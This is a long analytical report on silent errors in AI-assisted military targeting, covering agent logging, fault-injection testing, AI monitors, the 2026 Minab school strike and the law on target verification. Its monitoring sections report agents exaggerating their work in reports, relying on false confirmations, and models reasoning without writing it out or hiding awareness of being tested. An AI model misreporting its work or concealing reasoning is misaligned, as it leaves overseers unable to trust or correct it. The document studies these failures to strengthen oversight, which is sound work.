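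A report that exaggerates a real action is harder to catch than one that invents an action. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real client program. The test passed and the agent told the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung at the next attempt. Because the log contained a genuine test, a program that only looked for a matching action would have accepted the report. An agent that searches only within 100 metres and reports "no protected sites nearby" exaggerates in the same way. The paper's automatic checker missed some unsupported claims and raised false alarms, so the paper recommends it as an aid to human review.

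A log can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where the agent's log is signed and each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that later changes would show. The log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's own record shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside the logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The surviving records aren't enough to determine which happened. In a targeting pipeline, each agent should therefore have its own account, and the databases should keep their own logs of its queries. *AgentSight* (2025) gives another reason to keep two kinds of log. Tools that trace the agent's application miss what the agent does through other programs, while system logs capture those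 actions but not their purpose.

### A second source

A second source can reveal an error that leaves no trace in the log. Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of connecting agents. In two, the evidence reached the deciding agent by a single route. In the third, a copy also went directly to that agent. When the researchers inserted faults, agents completed 53.0% of tasks with the extra route and about 3% in each of the other arrangements. Among directly comparable cases, adding the route turned 19.3 to 27.0% of failures into successes, while switching to another model did so for 0.2 to 4.5%.

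However, both routes carried the same evidence from the same agent. The extra route protects against lost messages, but not against an outdated map. For targeting, a second source has to start from a separate observation, such as a drone flight over the workshop to check a registry entry. Two databases that copy the same registry count as one source, and provenance records should show their shared origin.

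### Inserting faults on purpose

Engineers can test a pipeline by deliberately breaking parts of it, a method called fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the modern practice to Netflix, which systematically caused failures in its own live services to see whether they would keep working. An armed force would presumably run such tests on a copy of its pipeline, since nobody should plant false entries in files for a real operation.

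Testers can take 300 files whose correct contents they know and insert one fault into each, such as a dead database, an outdated map or a list with its second half missing. They then run the files through the whole pipeline and count a miss whenever a fault reaches the approval stage without an alert. Even if there are no misses, the true miss rate could be above zero. At a miss rate of 1%, the chance of catching all 300 faults would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. A single miss would raise that bound to about 1.6%. By the rule of three, the upper bound after *n* trials without a miss is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 inserted faults without a miss.

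In the invented ten-step pipeline, a miss rate of 1% would cut the number of files with a silent error from about 96 in 1,000 to about 5. But the test has to meet several conditions.

Above all, the bound covers only faults like those the testers inserted. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to make their faults realistic by classifying 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects that connect agents to tools. With that mix of faults, agents' average score for completing tasks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger of two models did no better than the smaller. Explicit errors made up 71.2% of the mix, and plausible or malformed wrong content made up 19.1%. The researchers caution that the mix reflects reported incidents, not how often tools fail in operation. It may well understate silent failures, because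 somebody has to notice a fault before reporting it. A force that copied the mix could use most of its 300 trials to test explicit errors, which agents handle best.

An inserted fault tests the monitor only if it takes effect. In 55 of the 450 runs that Iannillo and colleagues planned with faults, no fault took effect, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. If the same share of 300 inserted faults did not take effect, about 263 trials would remain and the bound on the miss rate would be 1.1%. The trials should also be reasonably independent. Ten minor variations on each of 30 faults may provide little more information than 30 trials, and 30 trials without a miss give a bound of about 10%. The testers should also include files without faults, because a monitor that blocks every file would catch all 300 faults.

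The result applies to the version that the force tested. When He and colleagues had the airline's software falsely confirm a change, GPT-5.6 Luna read the unchanged booking before using the confirmation in all 29 runs, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro did so in none of 30. Across four models, removing a cue that prompted agents to reread the booking cut the number that did so from 61 of 115 to 18, and raised the number that relied on the false confirmation from 76 to all 115. A new model or a small change to the interface can therefore undo a good test result. New data can too, for example if a database category is renamed and the pipeline's old search term starts returning nothing.

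After an update, the old test result is still some evidence about the new version, but nobody can calculate how much. The force can repeat the test, much of it automatically. If it repeats only 60 trials and finds no misses, the upper bound on the new version's miss rate is about 5%. Some of the faults used in the test should be new each time, because engineers may otherwise tune the pipeline to pass a known test.

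### False alarms, delay and secrecy

People who see many false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously, a problem known as alert fatigue. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 target files contain a serious error, and that a monitor catches 9 of them but also blocks 5% of the other 990 files. About 50 of its roughly 59 alerts would then be false.

A false alarm rate of 5% may be optimistic for monitors that use AI. He et al. tested several automatic methods of judging from a log whether an agent had relied on a false value. One AI judge raised a false alarm in 5 of 32 runs without a fault, and in 16 of 20 runs with a fault that the agent had not relied on. A method based on rules learned from clean data raised no false alarms in 40 runs without a fault, but raised them in 29 of 32 runs with a fault that the agent had not relied on. The engineers who maintain the database would want to know about a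 fault even if the agent handled it well, but such a fault need not block the file. Sending the two kinds of alert to different people would spare the officer some unnecessary alerts.

The delay that instrumentation adds depends on the check. Software can compare dates or count fields almost instantly, while a new drone flight may take hours. Those hours may matter little if the target is a workshop, but a vehicle may be gone by then. A blocked file also has to wait until someone with the right knowledge is free, which fits poorly with the promise that the Pentagon's Agent Network will provide options "within seconds".

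Complete logs also create another copy of secret intelligence, which the engineers who maintain the software may not be cleared to read. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a system that can store a digital fingerprint of a query with the tool's name and the call's identifier. If a log held the fingerprint without the text, an investigator could confirm that a given query was the one the agent sent, but could not reconstruct a query that nobody had kept. Logs can also be lost through ordinary storage problems. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an hour of server logs disappears when the organisation moves its data, and the remaining records do not show whether anyone authorised one of the emails.

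### What monitors cannot see

A log can show that an agent opened two maps and used the older one, but not why. Investigators can look for the reason in the text that many models write while working through a problem. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that reading this text detects misbehaviour better than watching actions alone, although the leading models it tested were not perfectly monitorable. The method may be getting less effective. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than an earlier model's.

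Researchers have therefore turned to the activity inside the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild that state from the description, with closer reconstructions scoring better. The descriptions grew more informative with training and helped Anthropic find cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Lindsey, who works on this research at Anthropic, writes that the company already uses monitors built on such tools but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. These tools also require access to the model's internal activity, which an armed force that rents a commercial model may not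 have. They offer little help when an agent makes an honest mistake, such as trusting an old map, because there is no hidden doubt to find.

A second AI model can review the first one's work, but the two may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Using a different kind of AI as the reviewer may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge.

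Reading models' internal activity does not eliminate the errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims. Using their internal activity instead of their written answers reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. This improvement came from greater accuracy, since the errors were at least as correlated as before. Pairing models from different families made the errors less correlated, but both models still accepted some of the same false claims. The models judged fixed claims and did not review each other's work, so the figures may differ for a reviewing agent in a pipeline. A program that compares two dates at least has no training in common with the model it checks.

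Any monitor that works from a log also depends on the evidence in it. He et al. tested AgentRx, a tool that diagnoses agents' failures from their logs. It detected an agent's reliance on a false value in 93% of cases when evidence against the value had appeared before the agent first used it, but in 9% when no such evidence ever appeared. If a clinic opened in the workshop after every source was last updated, nothing in the log contradicts the file, so someone has to look at the building again. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

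## What went wrong in the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and American target records reportedly still listed it as military. The strike is a well-documented example of an attack that relied on an outdated record, although it may have little to do with AI agents.

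The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. The US government has not formally accepted this finding, and the Pentagon has not published the inquiry's results. Most public information about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. These officials agree about the outdated record but disagree about AI's role.

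### The attack and the death toll

The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives the fullest account of the morning. It was a school day, and hundreds of children were probably in the building when staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40. Staff called parents to collect their children, but many children were still waiting when the missiles hit.

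Witnesses and officials disagree about the time of the strike. Amnesty International cites the provincial governor, who put it at 10:45. A teacher quoted by Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, remembered the first missile at about 11:16. Airwars counts at least two missiles, while a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three.

Reported death tolls differ by source and date. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died (Ali and Stewart, 2026, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. State media settled on 168, a number that Iran's footballers later wore on pins at the World Cup. Some outlets treat 168 as the total, while others report it as the number of children and add 14 adults, which gives the figure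 of 182 in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official death toll from 168 to 156. The 156 dead were 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Many families could identify their dead only through DNA tests, which may explain why the early counts were too high. Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission gives the same two figures, though the mission may have used the same names. The best-supported minimum is therefore 157. Many reports call the building a girls' school, but the prosecutor's list of dead students has 73 boys and 47 girls.

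### How the old label survived

The school stood on the same block as buildings that the Guard's navy still used, which were a lawful target. Satellite images analysed by The New York Times show that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. Albergotti (2026) points out in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the school had its own website and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

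The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the armed forces develop targets, still coded the building as military when it passed its data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the data to set the coordinates for the strike. This is the best-supported part of the account. Two sources told Reuters that the people who prepared the target had apparently used outdated intelligence. Sources in a Washington Post story, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also pointed to an intelligence error in the target list.

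The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. If a site's use changes and no clerk or analyst types in the change, the old label stays. MIDB's automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes reporting in the Los Angeles Times.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. A US official told Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that this finding was not shared widely enough between agencies and the people developing targets did not know of it. The failure did not depend on AI. It was silent because the analyst's note was saved successfully and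 the database returned the record it held, so neither system produced an error.

According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old. An image from 2019 would already have shown the fence and the school's separate entrance, so the age of the imagery cannot fully explain the mistake. Albergotti suggests that reviewers who did not compare newer images with older ones had little reason to doubt the label. Reviewers who expected a walled building beside a naval base to be part of the base would see it that way.

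Under US procedure, intelligence officers are supposed to verify a target when DIA data is old, using material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. An optional further step, called target vetting, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

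### The warnings about old intelligence

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Two of them said that senior commanders did so for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war (Reed, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, 2026).

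The reported alerts concerned the age of the intelligence, and nothing in these accounts suggests that any alert identified the building as a school. If the accounts are right, the commanders knew that their list was old but not which entries were wrong. Reed cites the law professor Adil Haque, who noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old. Alerts may therefore have covered much of the list, and a planner who sees the same warning on hundreds of files has little reason to single out one of them. If the 2019 note had reached the platform, the warning on this file could have read "possible school". Without the note, the general alerts were probably easier to dismiss.

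Still, the alerts warranted a check, which is quick for a fixed building. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Gbele, Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) cites reports that the campaign struck nearly 2,000 targets in its first four days. If an analyst took 30 minutes per target to compare a recent image with an old one (an invented figure), checking 2,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or one working week for 25 analysts. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts posted to the regional commands. A full review of each target would take much longer, and the analysts had other work. But the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so the enemy did not impose the deadline.

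### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon launched a strategy in 2022 to reduce civilian harm. It called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

The programme's main office was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon report describes how the center lost most of its staff and scrapped a records database while it developed an AI assistant to speed up its work.

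In September, Bloomberg reported the most direct link between the staff cuts and the Minab strike. According to EconoTimes's summary, civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site beforehand, and Bloomberg connected their absence to the cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

It is unclear how much the cuts contributed. Bryant says people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date while the center was still working on it, so the cuts stopped the center from fixing an existing defect. Nobody has shown that a fully staffed center would have checked this building by February. But a civilian-harm assessment has to consider who lives and works around a target, so anyone doing one for the naval base would have had a fair chance of finding the school next door, even with a false label in the target database.

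### "Human error" or reliance on AI?

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data software were to blame. They considered this unlikely and attributed the strike to a common human error in wartime. The newspaper added that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

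Albergotti reported much the same in Semafor on 18 March, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. A permanent base would have come from a list that the United States had built over decades. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

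Bloomberg's September investigation gives Maven a larger role. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Guard facility, that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Maven had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Erfan (2026) lists the causes in Bloomberg's report as flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, a list that does not support the article's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

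The two accounts are partly compatible, since the March account explains where the false label came from and Bloomberg's helps explain why nobody questioned it. They conflict over whether the technology contributed at all. Bloomberg's sources seem better placed to know, because the officials quoted in March were describing preliminary findings less than two weeks after the strike. But outsiders cannot check either account, and each could serve someone's interests. Blaming ordinary human error would protect the reputation of an expensive programme, while blaming overreliance on software would draw attention away from the commanders who reportedly bypassed the alerts.

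The same mistake has happened without modern AI. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. According to the New York Times, military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, lists Minab among American strikes that officials later called tragic, including one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people.

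AI could still make an old mistake more persuasive. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis by Orenstein, suggests that Maven or a similar tool may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. A recommendation from a modern system looks like a fresh judgement, even if it rests on a label entered more than ten years earlier.

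No public evidence shows that an AI agent concealed an error. The published accounts do not mention an agent or specify which part of Maven produced the recommendation. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the software received a false label and passed it on, which is a data failure. It would be more than a data failure if Maven had removed the record's date or a re-verification alert before showing the site to an officer, but nobody has reported that it did.

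### What the Pentagon has not published

A general from outside Central Command led the formal investigation. Lawmakers say the general submitted a report in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A US official told CNN that the report was delayed because the failures, which went back years and involved several layers, needed further examination.

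Cohen's sources also said the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment. In that stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The US official replied that the investigation was supposed to replace this stage. One of Cohen's sources said the two could have been done at the same time.

Members of Congress from both parties have asked for more information. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had announced no release date as of 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

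Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether this file carried an alert, who dismissed it, or what Maven displayed beside its recommendation. They also do not know whether the DIA had newer information that it failed to send.

### Precautions that could have caught the error

The table matches the reported failures with possible precautions, most of them simple forms of instrumentation. It assumes that the press accounts are correct.

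| Reported failure | Did a warning reach the decision makers? | Precaution that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The target database kept its military label after the building became a school | Only about the age of the intelligence | An age limit that blocks the file until someone looks at the building again |
| The 2019 note stayed in a tool with no link to the database | No | A program that matches notes to target files by location |
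| Reviewers missed changes visible in satellite images | No | Automatic comparison of old and new images, and a cross-check against public maps |
| No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site | Unknown | A compulsory assessment of the target's surroundings |
| Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | Unknown | The source and date of the underlying record beside each recommendation |
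| Commanders bypassed alerts to re-verify old intelligence | Yes | A rule that removes unchecked targets from the list, and enough analysts to check them |

Software that compared the coordinates in the analyst's note with those in the target database could have raised an alert in 2019, almost seven years before the strike. Automatic checks against services such as Google Maps would not have required the note. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want such checks, which would flag anomalies for a person to review.

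The alerts about old intelligence are a different problem, because they reached people with the power to act, who reportedly went ahead anyway. More logging would not have changed their decision. A log could have shown who bypassed the alert and the reason they gave, which helps investigators and might make some commanders more careful. But preventing a bypass requires either a rule that the commander cannot waive alone or a commander willing to strike fewer targets on the first day.

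Even blocking a file offers limited protection if a senior officer can clear it with one sentence. An officer who has to clear several hundred files in a night will probably give the same reason for each. Requiring a recent image before anyone can clear the block would be stricter, since the officer would have to obtain evidence instead of just writing a reason. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

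### Was the verification adequate?

Neither Iran nor the United States is a party to Protocol I, so the lawyers who assessed the strike rely on customary law, which Human Rights Watch (2026) states in terms close to those of Article 57.

Orenstein concludes that the verification fell short. The data was years out of date, the target was a fixed installation, and unclassified satellite images showed that the building had become a school. Orenstein finds this "difficult to reconcile" with the duty to do everything feasible, and treats the failure to verify the intelligence as a violation separate from the attack on a civilian object. American doctrine supports this view. It requires current target data and a review of all available intelligence, and it does not allow officers simply to accept an existing database label. Because the armed force's own manual calls for such a check, it is hard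 to argue that one was impracticable.

Orenstein also observes that a military lawyer reviewing the file would not have found the error, because the lawyer would have relied on the same DIA classification. This points to a failure of the system more than of one person. The analysis dates from March, before CNN reported the bypassed alerts. Those reports strengthen Orenstein's conclusion about verification, since they suggest that senior officers knew a check was overdue.

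Gbele similarly concludes that, if Maven was in use, verification fell short when the building was classified. The condition seems unnecessary, because the DIA's label was wrong whether or not Maven repeated it. Gbele's argument about feasibility is stronger. Journalists identified the school from open sources, so a military with its own satellites could probably have done so too. The journalists knew where to look, whereas the military had thousands of sites to check. This is some reason to doubt that the military could have run an internet search for every target, but less reason to doubt that it could have rechecked the sites that the platform had already flagged as old.

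According to an article in Lawfare, US forces could have violated humanitarian law if they failed to take the measures needed to avoid civilian casualties, which include keeping no-strike lists up to date. On that view, a planner who checks the list on the day of the attack may not have done enough if nobody has maintained it.

The introduction to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) raises the question of why Iran would place a school next to a military facility. The question is fair because, under Protocol I, defenders must also keep civilians and military objectives apart as far as feasible. But under Article 51 of the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duty to take precautions. Having a school so close to the base also made it more important to check the target, since an error of one building could kill many children.

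In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) revisited the available evidence and the question of whether the strike violated humanitarian law. The UN fact-finding mission had already found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026).

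The judgments about verification mostly concern a label, a set of images and a list, all of which existed before Maven. Gbele argues that commanders who use AI in targeting must also assess the reliability of the system that supplies their intelligence.

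## Does the duty to verify a target cover the software that supplies the data?

Article 57 does not mention databases or software, and lawyers can read its duty to verify targets in two ways. On a broad reading, the duty extends to the systems that supply the information, so a force that lets an AI agent assemble target files has to check the agent as well as the target. On a narrow reading, the force may build and monitor its software however it likes, provided that somebody verifies the target properly before the strike.

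### The stages at which an error can enter

Much of the legal literature focuses on whether the human operator has enough time, knowledge and scepticism to catch a bad recommendation. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, looks for precautions outside the operator's control. The article makes a detailed case for the broad reading, though it concerns decision support systems in general, not agents.

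Wolf reasons from the rule's purpose, which is to reduce the chance of attacking civilians or civilian objects by mistake. An error at any of several stages before a strike can kill the same people, so Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage. The table lists these stages, with examples of silent failures that use the hypothetical drone workshop and are not Wolf's.

| Stage | What happens | Possible silent failure |
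|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Staff decide which kinds of people or objects the force may attack | Unlikely to come from AI so far, since Wolf found few signs that states use it here |
| Choice of method | The force decides whether people, software or both will sort targets from non-targets | It picks a tool that returns an empty list when a database is down |
| Choice of features | Staff choose the signs that mark a target | One sign depends on a register that nobody updates |
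| Classification | Software applies the signs, and a person accepts or rejects the result | A cut-off reply omits the flat above the workshop |
| Identification and location | Someone confirms that this is the chosen target and where it is | Misread coordinates point to another building |

To show why the duty cannot end with the legal judgement, Wolf imagines that staff gather extra evidence and correctly judge a factory to be a military objective. The force then attacks from high altitude to protect its pilots, who cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones at that height and bomb the wrong one. If the duty covered only the legal judgement, the force would have complied with it, which would make the staff's careful work pointless.

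Decision support systems can also add a step to verification. A soldier who meets someone in enemy uniform only has to classify that person as an enemy combatant. A system that classifies people from their data has to locate them later, so the force must also confirm that the person at a given place is the one the system classified.

Wolf comes closest to discussing silent failures when describing malfunctions in which software marks a person as a target even though the person does not show the chosen signs. If engineers can reduce such malfunctions by changing the software or hardware, Wolf counts the change as a precaution that the duty may require. If they can't, the force should consider the malfunctions when it chooses its method. On this view, repairing a connector that hides failed queries could be a legal precaution.

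However, an argument from purpose has no obvious stopping point, because better street maps and more database clerks would also make mistakes less likely. Wolf finds the limit in the word "feasible", which lets a force weigh the benefit to civilians against the military disadvantage. Supporters of the narrow reading find an earlier limit in the words that specify who has the duty and what they must verify.

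### Proxy features and thresholds

Software often cannot detect the fact that makes a person or an object a lawful target. It may instead detect a proxy feature, a sign that tends to accompany that fact. Even a uniform is a proxy feature, since it only indicates that soldiers belong to the enemy's armed forces, which is what makes them lawful targets. Where fighters wear no uniform, a system may combine many weaker signs. Wolf cites media reports that Israel used signs such as frequent changes of phone or address and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

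Such combinations of signs give a probability that a person belongs to the class of targets. In one of Wolf's examples, the probability is 90% for a person who shows all ten signs, perhaps 80% or 75% for nine signs, and perhaps 70% for eight. Someone has to set the threshold at which the software proposes a person as a target. A low threshold produces many false positives, and a high one misses many real targets.

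Wolf illustrates the trade-off with another hypothetical. If the commander requires a match with the full set of signs, one in every 100 people on the list will be a civilian, and the system will miss half of all real targets. If the commander accepts a match with 90% of the signs, the system will find more real targets but also list more civilians.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a town of 100,000 people has 1,000 fighters. The full match finds 500 of them and wrongly lists about five civilians. If a looser threshold finds 800 fighters, and 90% of the people it lists are fighters, it also lists about 89 civilians.

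The 99% depends partly on what share of the town's people are fighters. Suppose the force uses the same system and threshold in a town of the same size with only 100 fighters. The system would find 50 of them but still list about five civilians, so only about 91% of the people on the list would be fighters. A force that has measured 99% in one district therefore can't assume the same figure in another.

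The law is unsettled on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares national positions. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, while the British manual gives the target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the required certainty depends on the military advantage and the danger of misidentifying the target. It is therefore hard to say that 99% certainty is enough and 90% is not, but a commander who has no idea how often the software is wrong cannot judge whether the certainty is sufficient.

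### What happens when a source drops out

For systems that rely on proxy features, the first precaution Wolf suggests is to establish the false-positive rate. Knowing this rate helps a commander decide which further precautions are worthwhile. Halving the rate protects far more people if two in ten listed people are civilians than if one in 100 is.

A rate measured on clean data does not show what happens when a source drops out. An example that Wolf uses to explain how signs combine also illustrates this danger. A person who shows nine signs has a 90% probability of being a target, but a tenth sign, being female, would lower it to 0.1%. If the register that records sex stops responding and the software treats the blank as "not female", every woman with the other nine signs will score 90%. A test of the classifier alone would find no fault, because it applied its rule correctly to the data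 it received. In the workshop's file, the missing sign might be a clinic on the ground floor.

Average figures can hide this problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of the sites a system lists are false positives when every source works. A source is down for 2% of the listed sites, and 20% of those are false positives. The overall rate is then 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or 1.38%. In a sample of 1,000 listed sites, that means about 14 errors instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But about four of the 14 errors would be among the 20 sites for which a source was down.

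If measuring the rate of false positives is a precaution, measuring it with each data source switched off should be one too, because the commander needs the rate for the conditions in which the system will be used. A simpler alternative is to set the software to give no score when a source is missing. The force would then miss some real targets, at least until the source returned.

### Reliability as part of verification

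Sari reaches a similar result from the meaning of "verify", relying less on the rule's purpose. To verify a proposition is to establish it with evidence, which Sari divides into four steps. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether the target meets the legal definition, and confirms that the person or object about to be attacked is the one assessed.

The treaty expressly mentions only the legal decision, but Sari finds good support for a separate duty to assess reliability. The Protocol's rules on doubt presuppose that attackers have judged how far they can trust their information. The US Defense Department's law of war manual lists a review of the information's accuracy and reliability first among feasible precautions. An expert manual on air and missile warfare requires sources that are sufficiently recent and reliable by the standards of sound military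 practice. The Danish military manual goes further and calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another.

The assessment must also continue until the attack. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require staff to keep reassessing a target after it has been put on an approved list. Sari explains that legal validation at headquarters applies to the target as the folder describes it. Someone still has to match the folder to the actual building or person, and the legal judgement may be weeks old by then.

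An agent that fetches and merges records for a target file is gathering information, and when it chooses between conflicting records, it is also assessing their reliability. A planner who sees only the agent's summary cannot judge the records without knowing how old a map was or whether a search ran. Planners have always had to ask similar questions about informants and reconnaissance reports.

Sari writes about autonomous weapons such as the Israeli Harpy, which flies to a set area, searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives onto a match. Sari argues that the operator can't complete the verification before launch, because nobody has chosen a particular radar by then. The weapon carries out some of the steps, but the people who planned the attack remain bound by the duty. Sari concludes that such a weapon must be capable of the tasks delegated to it. By the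 same reasoning, an agent that gathers evidence should be able to tell a search that failed from one that found nothing, or work with software that can.

The ICRC disagrees with Sari about how much a machine may do. It accepts that machines can perform technical tasks but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. That view would allow an agent to collect records for an officer. But as Sari points out, technical and legal tasks are hard to separate. An agent that turns "receives drone parts" into "used for drone assembly" has done part of the legal assessment.

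In an article on Minab in Völkerrechtsblog, Gbele argues that commanders must assess their AI systems. The article suggests two legal bases for this, the duty to verify and the duty to take precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack. The duty to verify seems the better fit. The duty on means and methods aims to limit incidental harm, which is harm to civilians from an attack on something else, but a false target file leads to an attack on the civilians themselves.

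Gbele also says that the duty to verify remains the same whatever tools a force uses. This is easier to defend than the article's other claim, that the use of AI "expands the scope" of the duty, because an opponent could reply that new technology cannot expand a treaty. Commanders already had to assess the reliability of their intelligence, and that reliability now depends partly on software.

### Duties while the software is in development

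*Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024), a doctoral thesis on AI for targeting, applies the duty even earlier. The ICRC's 1987 commentary defines the "military operations" that require constant care broadly enough to include any activity of the armed forces "with a view to combat". Afina infers from this that the precautions cover intelligence collection as well as planning. Because planners increasingly depend on software's results, Afina argues that the precautions must also cover the software's development, training and testing.

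A state that buys such software would have to require its contractors to find and remove errors in the training data, and to keep the data accurate throughout the system's life. Afina notes that outdated data on the locations of military objectives could lead to strikes on civilian buildings. This work is expensive and slow, so developers may be tempted to skimp on it. Afina thinks the state may breach its duty to take precautions if they deliberately skip feasible checks. But a state that has done everything one could reasonably expect does not necessarily violate that duty just because some errors remain.

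Afina's example of the al-Jalaa tower in Gaza shows why removing errors can be difficult. Israel destroyed the building in May 2021 and said that Hamas military intelligence had operated there. The Associated Press and Al Jazeera, which had offices in the tower, said they had seen no sign of this. If a military trained software on its own record of the strike, the software would learn the official classification but not that it was disputed. Every field in the record could be complete and correctly formatted, so automatic checks would not flag it.

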